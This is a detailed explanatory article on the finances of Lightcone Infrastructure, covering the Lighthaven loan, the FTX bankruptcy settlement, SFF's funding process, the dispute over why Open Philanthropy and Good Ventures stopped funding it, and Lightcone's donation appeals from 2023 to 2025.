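# Lightcone Infrastructure: its fundraising, its finances and the loss of Open Philanthropy's support

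## What Lightcone runs and who paid for it before 2024

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka. It runs the online forum LessWrong, a smaller research site called the AI Alignment Forum, and Lighthaven, a converted hotel that it rents out for conferences and research programmes. For most of its history Lightcone had no working legal entity of its own and operated as a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity known for its workshops on clear thinking. CFAR took in Lightcone's donations and employed its staff, an arrangement that American charities call fiscal sponsorship.

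Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, started LessWrong in 2009 after blogging alongside the economist Robin Hanson. The community that formed there calls itself rationalist. Its members share an interest in how people form accurate beliefs, and many expected, long before most of the public, that AI would become powerful enough to threaten human survival. In *Bits and bricks*, Habryka told the podcaster Patrick McKenzie that Yudkowsky tired of moderating the site and left around 2015. Trolls and spam then overran it, and its ageing code did not work properly on phones.

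Habryka, then still a computer science student, asked for permission to revive LessWrong. By his account on Manifund, a crowdfunding site where he sought money in 2024, he rewrote the software from scratch, relaunched the site in late 2017 and added the AI Alignment Forum the next year. Nate Soares, a prominent figure in AI safety, had bet against the revival and conceded in 2021. According to Habryka's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), a long appeal for donations and the fullest public account of Lightcone's finances, most measures of activity had grown four to five times since 2017. The staff stayed small, with about one lasting hire a year and a core team of seven.

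### The hotel, the loan and the owner

Lightcone went into property because users kept telling it they lacked collaborators and good feedback, and a website could do little about that. In 2021 it opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk. It then bought the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel Habryka knew from CFAR's workshops, with about five buildings around a courtyard. The sale closed around 4 November 2022.

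The purchase price was $16.5M, and *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* puts the renovation at about $6M. Habryka gave a figure of $7M to $8M in a comment, but that included $1.2M for a house next door, so the two roughly agree. He attributed the overrun to water damage and mould. A $20M loan covered the purchase and $3.5M of the later spending. Most of the remaining $3M or so came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Open Philanthropy, two grantmakers that had supported Lightcone's other work.

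Lightcone owes about $1M a year on the loan, or 5%. Some critics argue that these payments are repaying an interest-free loan and that Lightcone misuses the word "interest", but the tax record suggests otherwise. At the end of 2024, CFAR still reported $20.8M of secured debt, which is more than the original sum. If the payments were repaying the loan, the debt should have begun to shrink.

The lender was Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company. A LessWrong user first raised its name in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, after finding it in the county's property records beside an "assignment of rents", which lets a lender collect a building's income if the borrower defaults. The user also noticed Slimrock on the list of creditors of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, and wondered about a connection. After a reply, the user accepted a more ordinary explanation, that FTX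 had thousands of creditors and a sympathetic private lender might well offer better terms than a bank. Court papers from 2024 describe Slimrock's $20M loan and a deed of trust on the property, which works much like a mortgage. Press coverage of the case identified the company's owner as Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, and Habryka has himself written of "the mortgage from Jaan Tallinn".

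The sources conflict on who owns the campus. Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, a company that appears in the court papers alongside CFAR and Lightcone, bought it in 2022, and CFAR listed the property on its own tax returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024. On its Form 990 for 2024 (the return that American charities must file and make public), CFAR reported $22.0M of land, buildings and equipment against the $20.8M of debt. But critics quote Habryka as having written, when people asked whether a lawsuit put the campus at risk, that "100% of the equity in Lighthaven is owned by a Jaan Tallinn owned company", with the caveat that the details were "a bit messy". Taken literally, this would make Tallinn the owner and Lightcone something like a tenant.

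Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., the separate nonprofit that has since taken over the work, reported no real estate. Siviq, a website that republishes charity tax returns, lists the nonprofit's total assets at the end of 2024 as $792,451, nearly all cash, with no mortgage. The nonprofit made a grant of $158,765 that year to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, a separate organisation. Habryka had incorporated the nonprofit in 2022 but left it idle, with $50 in the bank, until 2024, so anyone who gave to Lightcone before then was legally giving to CFAR. He was the sole voting member of its board when it began work, and two outside members joined in January 2025.

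The quoted remark can be reconciled with the filings if "equity" means, as it often does in property, what would be left for the owner after paying off the debt. Habryka guessed that most buyers would pay about $15M for Lighthaven, because they would turn it back into an ordinary hotel, though he thought $20M a fairer value for a working conference venue. At either figure, repaying the loan would use up the whole value, and a creditor who seized the company would get little. That would explain why he thought the campus safe from a lawsuit. This is an inference, because the remark is second-hand and it is unclear from the tax figures and the court's description of the loan whether a Tallinn company also holds a share in the LLC. It is well supported that Tallinn's company has first claim on the property if Lightcone stops paying.

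### Three funders

Lightcone never expected rent to cover all of this. Habryka originally planned for Lighthaven to lose about $1M a year and for donors to cover the loss, and LessWrong earns almost nothing. Most of the money came from SFF, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, which was the grant programme of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange. The Future Fund shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy's support ended later, for disputed reasons.

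In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had shrunk as a result from an $8M-a-year organisation to a $3M-a-year one, mostly during 2023. The drop exaggerates how much ordinary activity Lightcone gave up, because a good part of the $8M was probably building work that was going to end anyway. The same appeal puts average spending from 2020 to early 2023 at about $2.3M a year, excluding the construction of Lighthaven.

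### FTX: from grants to a settlement

Habryka says FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for Lighthaven but pressed it to expand aggressively. He has conceded that without FTX, nobody would have been willing to risk funding the project in advance. FTX's grants to Lightcone came to about $4M, all in 2022. Habryka wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Lightcone had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on the shared offices and the two websites.

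FTX paid another $1M as the deposit on the hotel, wiring two payments of $500,000 in July and August 2022 to a title company (the firm that holds a buyer's deposit until a sale completes). The money was due back to FTX once the purchase closed. The purchase closed on 4 November, but FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the title company could find nobody at FTX to take the money. Habryka maintained that Lightcone had never owned the money and that the title company was simply holding it.

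American bankruptcy law lets the estate of a failed company recover certain payments the company made shortly before it collapsed, even from a recipient who acted in good faith and has spent the money. Charities are exposed to this because they give donors nothing of equal value in return. One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that the British and American arms of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement, had already paid a sum equal to everything they received from FTX in 2022.

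Lightcone could not do the same. It ran out of cash in early 2023, after paying for the renovation, and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. Habryka asked both remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to meet existing bills. He also left some of the estate's messages unanswered for months while he interviewed bankruptcy lawyers, who all advised him to wait. He later called that advice "kind of a mistake". Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it held in cash and other assets. The estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer.

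The estate then sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's copy of the court's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The defendants were CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and the FTX Foundation. The main claim was for the recovery of fraudulent transfers, a legal category that does not require fraud by the recipient. The estate sought a total of almost $5M for the grants and the hotel deposit.

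The estate also alleged, "upon information and belief", that a material part of the last grant, $1.5M for general support in October 2022, had gone into buying and renovating the hotel. Lawyers use that phrase for claims they hope to prove later. Habryka denied the allegation. His account of the spending is plausible because the Slimrock loan was large enough to cover the whole price, but FTX provided the deposit, and a grant for general support frees other money for building.

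The court never ruled on the point. In June 2024 the two sides agreed to give the defendants more time to respond, and by the end of the year they had settled. Lightcone's account, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, puts the settlement at $1.7M, which Habryka called around half of what FTX had given. By his own figure of $4M in grants, it was closer to 43%. Legal fees took another 15%, or about $600,000, and the dispute took up most of his working energy for a year. It is unclear what happened to the $1M deposit.

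Lightcone did not have $1.7M either. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corp, SFF's parent organisation, supplied it as an advance on money that Tallinn might otherwise have donated later.

### How SFF decides, and what reaches Lightcone

Once or twice a year, SFF assembles a rotating group of "recommenders", usually people whose judgement Tallinn respects, rather than relying on programme staff. They evaluate the applicants and recommend how to divide the available money, using a software-run procedure called the S-Process. Tallinn, as the main funder, then makes the donations, which do not come from an SFF endowment.

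Lightcone loses money at two points in this process, the first of which is recusal. SFF bars recommenders from directing money to organisations with which they have close ties, and Lightcone's staff are friends with many of the people SFF tends to recruit. Habryka estimates that about half of the recommenders in a typical round cannot recommend Lightcone. He believes Lightcone therefore receives substantially less than it would from a panel without such ties. That seems likely, though the size of the loss depends on how highly the recused recommenders would have rated Lightcone, and their friendships with its staff would bias those ratings.

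The second loss comes after SFF recommends a grant. To recover part of the settlement money, Tallinn pays Lightcone only 50% of the recommended amount until he has withheld a total of $1.29M. Lightcone calls this "garnished" funding, after the legal practice of deducting a debt from someone's wages before they are paid. The $1.29M is $410,000 less than the $1.7M advanced because Tallinn thought the lower figure was fairer.

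If SFF recommended $1M for Lightcone in each of three rounds, Lightcone would receive $500,000 in cash in each of the first two, and the other $500,000 would count towards the debt each time. That would leave $290,000 to recover in the third round, so Lightcone would receive $710,000, and after that the full amount of any later recommendation. Clearing the debt takes $2.58M of recommendations.

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka made a deliberately rough calculation that Lightcone had one sixth of its 2022 funding left. Two of its three funders had gone, and half of the third's money was going to pay for work done under an FTX grant. The calculation treats the three funders as equal in size. It also counts the withheld half purely as a loss, although Lightcone had already benefited from that money in the settlement and the deduction stops at a fixed sum.

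Tallinn is unusual in being both a donor and a lender to Lightcone. He is the main source of SFF's money and paid for much of the FTX settlement, and Lightcone pays his company yearly interest on the Lighthaven loan. Some of what he gives Lightcone can therefore return to him as interest, and Lightcone's survival depends about as much on his decisions as a lender as on his decisions as a donor.

Lightcone is also tied to SFF through the S-Process, which it helped build. The two organizations together wrote the application and the algorithms, which are also used by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that Lightcone ran. Habryka estimates that over $100M was distributed this way in five years. His best guess is that the system roughly doubled the good that money did, and he is more confident of a gain of 20 to 30%. He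 gave no calculation, joking instead that the proof was too large for the margin.

Habryka acknowledges the conflict of interest, writing that building funding systems that pay their own builder is "ripe with potential concerns about corruption and bad incentives". For that reason Lightcone did not apply to Lightspeed Grants, and it avoided both the Long-Term Future Fund, where Habryka worked part-time as a fund manager, and a sister fund under the same organisation. He says the conflict costs Lightcone money, because it cannot draw on the funding systems it helps to run. SFF is the exception, since Lightcone builds its software and also takes its grants. SFF's recusal rules and Tallinn's own judgement are the protection against favouritism there.

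## Why Open Philanthropy's funding ended: two accounts

Open Philanthropy researches grants and recommends them to donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For years Good Ventures almost never rejected a recommendation, so people looking for money treated the two as a single funder. In 2024 Good Ventures ruled out several kinds of work, and Lightcone lost its funding.

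Open Philanthropy's support had already shrunk by then. In 2022 it recommended two grants worth $4.5M over two years for Lightcone's general work, which included LessWrong and the shared offices in Berkeley. In 2023 it recommended two more, worth $2.96M over two years. Of this, $2.59M was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. An exit grant is a last payment that gives an organisation time to replace a departing funder.

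Open Philanthropy was therefore withdrawing support from part of Lightcone's work before Good Ventures announced anything. Some of that work was ending anyway. Lightcone itself decided in early 2023 to close the Berkeley offices, according to an announcement reproduced in the forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*

But Lightcone also wanted money to develop and run the software behind SFF and Lightspeed Grants. Habryka wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy kept him waiting for six months, never asked how much he needed, and then told him it would fund only LessWrong. He had gathered from its staff that they considered the grantmaking software a waste of time. He conceded that it was not crazy of them to leave that work to Tallinn, who benefited from it most directly. In this account he attributed the refusal to the staff's opinion of the projects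 and did not mention anyone's reputation.

That is hard to reconcile with Habryka's later claim, in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that none of Lightcone's past funders had come to think it less cost-effective. The claim may well be true of LessWrong, but the exit grant suggests that Open Philanthropy's staff were never as keen on the rest of Lightcone's work as he implied.

### What Good Ventures announced

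In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", worth less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would also stop taking on new causes by default. It said that rapid growth had overstretched its leaders, who wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly and had time to follow. Good Ventures apologised to the grantees it was dropping and called the decision "not reflective of the value of their work". It took sole responsibility, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision. It also acknowledged that it was probably passing up significant chances to do good.

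Open Philanthropy put its total giving at more than $750M a year in its review of 2023, so the 5% ceiling on the exits was about $37M a year, or a little less once other donors' money is taken out. Lightcone's last grants averaged about $1.5M a year, so most of the money at stake probably had nothing to do with Lightcone.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum and gave research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which his staff had hoped to explore, as one example. Rethink Priorities, a research group, later reported that Good Ventures had also left work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Neither Good Ventures nor Berger named Lightcone or any other rationalist organisation in the announcement.

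Most public information about the reasons comes from the long discussion under Berger's post, where Moskovitz answered his critics, chiefly Habryka. Moskovitz has since deleted his account, and the forum now shows his comments as anonymous. Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton point this out in the notes to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode in which Habryka set out his side at length. They warn that other people's comments also appear as anonymous, though readers can usually tell from the replies which are Moskovitz's.

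### Moskovitz's case

Moskovitz's main point was that he had enough money, but every cause also used up attention, energy and political influence, and caused him stress. He had failed to foresee this while Good Ventures was expanding. He could accept these burdens when he was convinced of the work. His political giving, for example, made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it. He had also thought about insect welfare for a long time, but was not persuaded that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows and pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

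He also felt responsible for what grantees did. Good Ventures had first tried to deal with troublesome grants individually, but he found that he could not predict well enough from his first impression how a grant would turn out. He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the results too often to trust people by default. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. The remaining option was broad exclusions, which he knew would shut out some good work. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if funding it seemed likely to do good on balance.

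Several people suggested that Moskovitz could distance himself from the grants, for instance by endowing an independent body that would choose its own grantees. He replied that he had once proposed this himself and his team had told him it was naive. He cited a grant that Good Ventures made in 2019 to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed him, and a public clarification barely helped.

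Moskovitz's objection to the rationalists in particular concerned decoupling, their term for judging an idea separately from its holder's other opinions. He accepted that a community working on hard questions should follow arguments to unpopular conclusions. But he thought that in practice decoupling had become "a kind of purity test" in which people with fringe opinions were welcome as long as they also held one contrarian view that was true. He believed rationalists made room for such people even at events that were not their own. In his view, if they wanted complete freedom in how they spent money, they should find funders who sincerely shared their approach.

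Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up and find that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. He did not name an event, but some readers connected his remarks with Manifest, a forecasting conference that had just taken place at Lighthaven and that critics attacked for hosting people with racist views. One of its organisers has said that Manifest never received money from Open Philanthropy. If Moskovitz did mean Manifest, his connection to it was probably the venue, since Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Lighthaven's renovation.

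### Habryka's case

Habryka replied that limited attention could not explain the treatment of Lightcone. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded and wanted to focus on more. If Moskovitz had no time to assess Lightcone, he could leave that to Open Philanthropy's staff, as he always had. To Habryka, this looked more like "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" among people who shared Moskovitz's aims than like narrowing priorities. He asked that Lightcone be judged by its effect on the risk from AI, and argued that if the rationalist community was as flawed as Moskovitz thought, the flaws would show up in poor results.

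He suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the excluded work, that Open Philanthropy had no time to change their minds, and that the work was either bad for their reputation or odd enough to harm them in other ways.

Habryka worried more about the effect on honest inquiry. He argued that nobody yet knows which questions about AI will matter, and that some of the important ones sound strange. For instance, whether AI systems have interests of their own bears on how people should try to control them. He thought that if the field's largest funder withdraws from subjects that might embarrass it, even researchers whose own grants are safe learn which conclusions to avoid. He reported that Open Philanthropy's staff were already more guarded.

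He also thought the policy would fail to achieve its own aims. In his view, strange and neglected questions had drawn other wealthy donors to the field, among them Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. He thought that a donor who gives way to criticism invites more of it. He also argued that the public lets billionaires buy yachts without defending each purchase, so Moskovitz could give money away without explaining every grant. The Boudin episode is a fair objection to this last argument, because people do hold donors to account for political causes but not for yachts. Moskovitz doubted that Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's example, and neither man could prove his view.

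Habryka had lost a major funder, and in the same discussion he wrote that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". His description of the new policy could still be accurate, but his lack of neutrality is a reason to prefer Moskovitz's own statements about his motives.

### What each man conceded

The two accounts were closer than later summaries suggest. Moskovitz at first called Habryka's guess about reputation and oddness "basically right", though he thought the harm fell on the whole effective altruism movement, not just on him and Tuna. He then struck the passage out, complaining that readers had universally misunderstood what he was agreeing to. He had taken the phrase about oddness to cover much more than publicity, but people were citing him as if publicity were the only concern. Elsewhere in the thread, he called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily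 narrow mental frame". He asked people to use his own words instead of paraphrasing him.

Moskovitz also conceded that the exclusions were broad and that his decisions were having a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. When Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his efforts to bring in other funders, Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and took much of the responsibility for the lost time.

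Habryka said he had never accused Moskovitz of lying and called his summary of the decision reasonable. He agreed that he should take Moskovitz's alienation seriously as evidence of how rationalists came across. He also insisted that he had not meant publicity alone. In a description close to Moskovitz's own, he said that each grant Moskovitz doesn't endorse lowers his standing, uses up his political capital and obliges him to defend it. Because Moskovitz has limited time for that, Habryka said, he restricts himself to grants he is glad to stand behind.

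### Reputation or responsibility

A year later, in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka again put most emphasis on Moskovitz's concern for his reputation, which he said had grown around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe, not just safe, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided and said that Habryka, too, was unhappy about this. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode and sent a written response instead.

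In the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one listener objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected this description as an oversimplification. Habryka disagreed. He thought Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline but was frustrated by particular misinterpretations and uncomfortable with what his own remarks implied.

The pattern of the cuts is some evidence that avoiding bad press was not Moskovitz's first aim. A forum user observed that most of the hostile press about effective altruism concerned AI risk and FTX-style billionaire philanthropy. A donor mainly trying to avoid bad press would have cut AI safety early, and Moskovitz did the opposite. He also repeatedly welcomed the idea of other donors paying for the excluded work. That would do little for the movement's image, since journalists would still describe Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue,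 but Moskovitz would no longer be the one paying for it.

Moskovitz said that Good Ventures had looked for the overlap of "low conviction + highest pain potential". Reputation was clearly a large part of the pain, as the Boudin story shows, so Habryka was right to include it in his explanation. But the podcast's account leaves out Moskovitz's lack of conviction about this cause, which mattered because he put up with criticism over causes he believed in.

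Another forum user, who admitted to knowing little of the background, suggested that Moskovitz simply thought some of what the community tolerated was morally wrong and did not want to support it. The user added that people tend to talk about reputation in such cases to avoid a long argument about the substance. Moskovitz's remark about paying for a platform fits this reading well.

### Merit or association

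Habryka's case that Good Ventures did not judge Lightcone by its results is more convincing. Good Ventures said it was not judging the value of the work it was dropping, and Moskovitz wrote that he had no time to evaluate the people involved.

Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that, under the resulting rule, Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for an organisation that did almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of its work and there was a strong case for the rest. He said the exact boundaries were unclear. The announcement contains no such rule, so Habryka is the only source for its wording. There is better evidence that the rule existed, because Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, commented under the appeal that Good Ventures had decided "to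 exit this broad space".

Habryka could be right that Good Ventures restricted funding for rationality work but wrong about how strict the restriction was. He probably made that mistake in a related dispute about right-of-centre AI advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy and posts as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of this advocacy, another limit it had not announced. But he said its boundaries were fuzzy and nowhere near as strict as a claim then going around, that Good Ventures would avoid anything even slightly right of centre. Habryka had defended a version of that claim.

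It is also hard to call this guilt by association. The charge would be fair if Good Ventures had cut off a laboratory because its researchers posted on LessWrong, but Lightcone's work is to run the community's forum and meeting place. Who gathers there, and under what norms, is a large part of what a grant to Lightcone pays for, so a donor who thinks those norms do harm is judging the work, even if he has not measured it.

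### Would Open Philanthropy have renewed?

Habryka wrote in late 2024 that most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Rose spoke highly of LessWrong, but said that because Good Ventures had left the area, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, or at what level. "I'm not sure where we would have landed there," he wrote.

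Good Ventures' decision cost Lightcone something over $1M a year, at a rough guess from the earlier grants. That is well short of the $2.25M a year it had been getting under the 2022 grants. LessWrong and new projects had received about $1.3M a year under the 2023 grants, and without the decision a renewal on that scale seems more likely than not. Open Philanthropy seems unlikely to have resumed funding the rest of Lightcone's work, since it had just paid to end that support.

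Open Philanthropy could also have looked for a different donor. Berger said it was open to this for the excluded areas, and Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly sent right-of-centre projects to other funders. Habryka doubted that it would help much. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, a figure Muehlhauser rejected. He also thought a large new donor would do better to hire its own staff, because Open Philanthropy's staff would keep worrying about Moskovitz's reputation. It is unclear whether anyone at Open Philanthropy tried to find another donor for Lightcone.

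### The partial reopening in 2025

In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding some of the areas it had ruled out. These were digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as research on the long-term future. Good Ventures would decide on the policy work and the smaller areas case by case. Berger did not mention rationality community building, and he played down the change because Open Philanthropy by then had more donors to turn to.

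The following month, the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving and told its newsletter readers that the new name better reflected its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In principle, working with many donors makes it easier for its staff to recommend Lightcone to someone other than Moskovitz.

It had not happened by December 2025. That month, Lightcone Infrastructure told prospective donors that many of its former institutional funders had stopped giving, or gave much less, because of political or institutional constraints. Habryka added that the Coefficient Giving staff responsible for assessing Lightcone thought it was probably still highly cost-effective but could not recommend a grant.

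Private documents could settle much of what remains in dispute. Habryka has referred to an email he received about the change, which might show whether Good Ventures objected to particular projects or to the community as a whole. Any written guidance from Good Ventures to Open Philanthropy would show how strict the rule was and whether reputation was the stated reason. Open Philanthropy's internal case for the 2023 exit grant would explain why its staff gave up on everything but LessWrong, and any draft of a renewal would show how much funding Lightcone lost.

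## The public appeals and what the accounts show

In 2023 Lightcone posted a request for funding on the Effective Altruism Forum. FTX had collapsed, Open Philanthropy was withdrawing part of its support, and the hotel was still under repair. Lightcone listed its work on LessWrong, the campus and grantmaking software, along with a looser category it called "community crisis management", which included investigating harm caused by the community's institutions.

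A few private donors did most to keep Lightcone open that year. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1M each, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. These gifts totalled $2.15M, at a time when Lightcone's spending was falling towards $3M a year. It is unclear whether the donors were responding to the forum post or to a private approach.

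Crowdfunding brought in far less. When Habryka was setting up the separate nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure asked for $1M on Manifund and raised $82,005.

### The appeal of late 2024

Lightcone made its first large appeal to LessWrong's readers in late 2024. It had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3M for the next twelve months, because two $1M interest payments on Lighthaven fell in that period. The first had been due in early November 2024, but Lightcone had negotiated a delay until March. The second was due in November 2025. After that, Habryka expected to need about $2M a year.

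He set a milestone for each million. The first would cover the delayed interest and keep Lightcone running until May. The second would keep it running until the November payment was due, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of the year.

One reader wanted to fund only some of Lightcone's projects. Habryka replied that this was impractical, because $2M of the $3M was interest and missing a payment would leave Lightcone close to bankruptcy. Even laying off its specialist programmers and a third of its core staff, he said, would cut spending by only about 20%. But he also forecast that Lighthaven's rent would cover the campus's running costs and one of the two interest payments. In that case, donors would be paying for $1M of interest and about $2M of other work, so they had more to decide about than he implied.

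Habryka also wanted to treat donors better. He thought he had neglected all but the very largest, and that people who had benefited from LessWrong would be better supporters than distant philanthropists who knew little about the work. Donors who gave $1,000 received a T-shirt, and those who gave $5,000 got a place on a public leaderboard. Another $1,000 option was a bench with a plaque, but so many people wanted one that Lightcone ran short of benches and doubled the price. A LessWrong user called drethelin opened the appeal with a gift of $150,000, and Lightcone named the north-west gardens after him for at least two years. In the next appeal, donors could name a meeting room or a gazebo for $20,000.

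Many of the smaller donors explained their gifts in the comments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000, an amount he chose so that LessWrong would be reasonably well funded if every user followed a similar policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave $10,000 with his wife. Another donor nearly gave $10 but gave $1,000 after working through nine considerations, and a reader who saw that comment then gave $10.

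The appeal raised just over $2M, about $1M short of its target. Grants from SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 allowed Lightcone to pay the deferred interest. Without them, it would have borrowed against the roughly $1M house it owns next to Lighthaven, at rates Habryka considered poor.

Lightcone had previously avoided the EA Infrastructure Fund because Habryka worked for its sister fund, where he still worked in 2025. He did not expect a second grant from the Infrastructure Fund because he thought its incoming leaders would worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

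Lightcone gave two different dates for the deferral in its December 2025 appeal. In the main text, it wrote that it postponed the 2024 payment to 2025, but in a footnote it wrote that a payment moved from 2023 to 2024. The main text is almost certainly right, because it matches what Habryka wrote during the delay and because the footnote itself ties the deferral to the $3M appeal, which Lightcone made in late 2024.

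### Lighthaven's forecasts and results

Lighthaven has both earned and cost much more than Habryka expected. He published a forecast for each year, and the later appeals give the results. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
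| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The 2024 forecast dates from 2023 and the 2025 forecast from late 2024. Habryka drew up the 2024 results shortly before the year ended and included that year's interest, which Lightcone had not yet paid. Lightcone gave total costs of about $3.6M for 2025, and subtracting the interest leaves $2.6M for running the campus.

In 2024 costs and revenue were each $0.8M above Habryka's forecast, so the shortfall was what he had predicted. For 2025 he expected revenue to grow by more than 40% and running costs to stay flat, because he saw waste he could cut and some 2024 costs would not recur. Running costs instead rose by $1M. Revenue was only $0.6M above the forecast, and Lighthaven fell about $400,000 short of breaking even.

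The rent exceeded the running costs by about $600,000 in 2025, but Lighthaven loses money because of the interest. Habryka's suggestion in 2024 that it would soon subsidise Lightcone's other projects now looks optimistic.

Property tax accounted for about $300,000 of the 2025 costs. Lightcone applied for an exemption a little over a year before the December 2025 appeal. Habryka said applications usually take two to three years to process, so an answer could come as late as the end of 2027. If the exemption is granted, Lightcone will get back the tax it paid while waiting. Habryka said Lighthaven would then have "basically" broken even in 2025, although on his rounded figures it would still be about $100,000 short.

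Most of the revenue comes from outside organisations that rent the campus. Lightcone's own events make little difference. LessOnline, its yearly festival for bloggers, made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025 after roughly breaking even the year before. Inkhaven, a month-long residency at which 41 writers each published a post every day, lost about $50,000 by Habryka's estimate, mainly because Lightcone could have rented the space to someone else.

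### Where the donations went in 2025

Lightcone used about $3.1M of donations in 2025: $0.4M covered Lighthaven's shortfall, $1.7M went to LessWrong and the other projects, and $1M paid the interest deferred from 2024. The shortfall already includes the interest for 2025, so Lightcone paid about $2M of interest that year. Rent covered more than half of the 2025 interest.

In total, $1.4M of the $3.1M, or about 45%, went to Lighthaven. That share should fall sharply in 2026, when there is no deferred payment. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a page on the donation site Every.org, gives a slightly higher figure of around $500,000 for Lighthaven's support over the previous year, excluding the deferred interest. Lightcone wrote that page before finishing the full appeal, so the $400,000 figure is probably more accurate.

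The other projects earned little. For example, the AI Futures Project paid Lightcone about $100,000 to build the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI. Habryka said this was less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the work.

Donations over the year almost exactly matched the $3.1M. That was close to what Habryka had projected, but it left Lightcone with no reserve.

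### How far the filed accounts confirm this

Lightcone is the only source for these 2025 totals, since the tax returns end with 2024. The returns give only a rough check on the late-2024 appeal. Habryka wrote that Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank when the appeal opened, and the new nonprofit reported almost $800,000 at the end of December. Both figures can be right, because donations arrived in between. The deferral might help explain why CFAR's secured debt at the end of 2024 was larger than the original loan, if the lender added the unpaid interest to the balance.

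A tax return for 2025 would be difficult to compare with Lightcone's summary. That year Lightcone became a fiscal sponsor itself and received about $1M for other people's projects, without charging them a fee. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes AI safety grants, also became a Lightcone programme. Treating all of the nonprofit's contributions as money for LessWrong and Lighthaven would therefore overstate Lightcone's income by $1M or more. Lighthaven's rent could lead to income being understated, because Lightcone's own accounts assign the campus to a separate company.

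The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* is the best outside record of Lightcone's funding for the year. SFF recommended $34.33M in total, including $1,311,000 for Lightcone's general work, the fifth-largest sum on the published list. It recommended another $1,197,000 for four projects that receive their money through Lightcone's nonprofit: AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures, and the research of John Wentworth and David Lorell.

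### The appeal for 2026

By December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month of spending in the bank. It asked for $3M for the following year, although it needed only about $2M to continue as before, which for Habryka included at least one more major project and one or two new staff. With more than $2M, he wanted to build AI writing and research tools for LessWrong, hire contractors and perhaps produce videos about AI risk. He also wanted a reserve so that Lightcone would not face the same emergency a year later.

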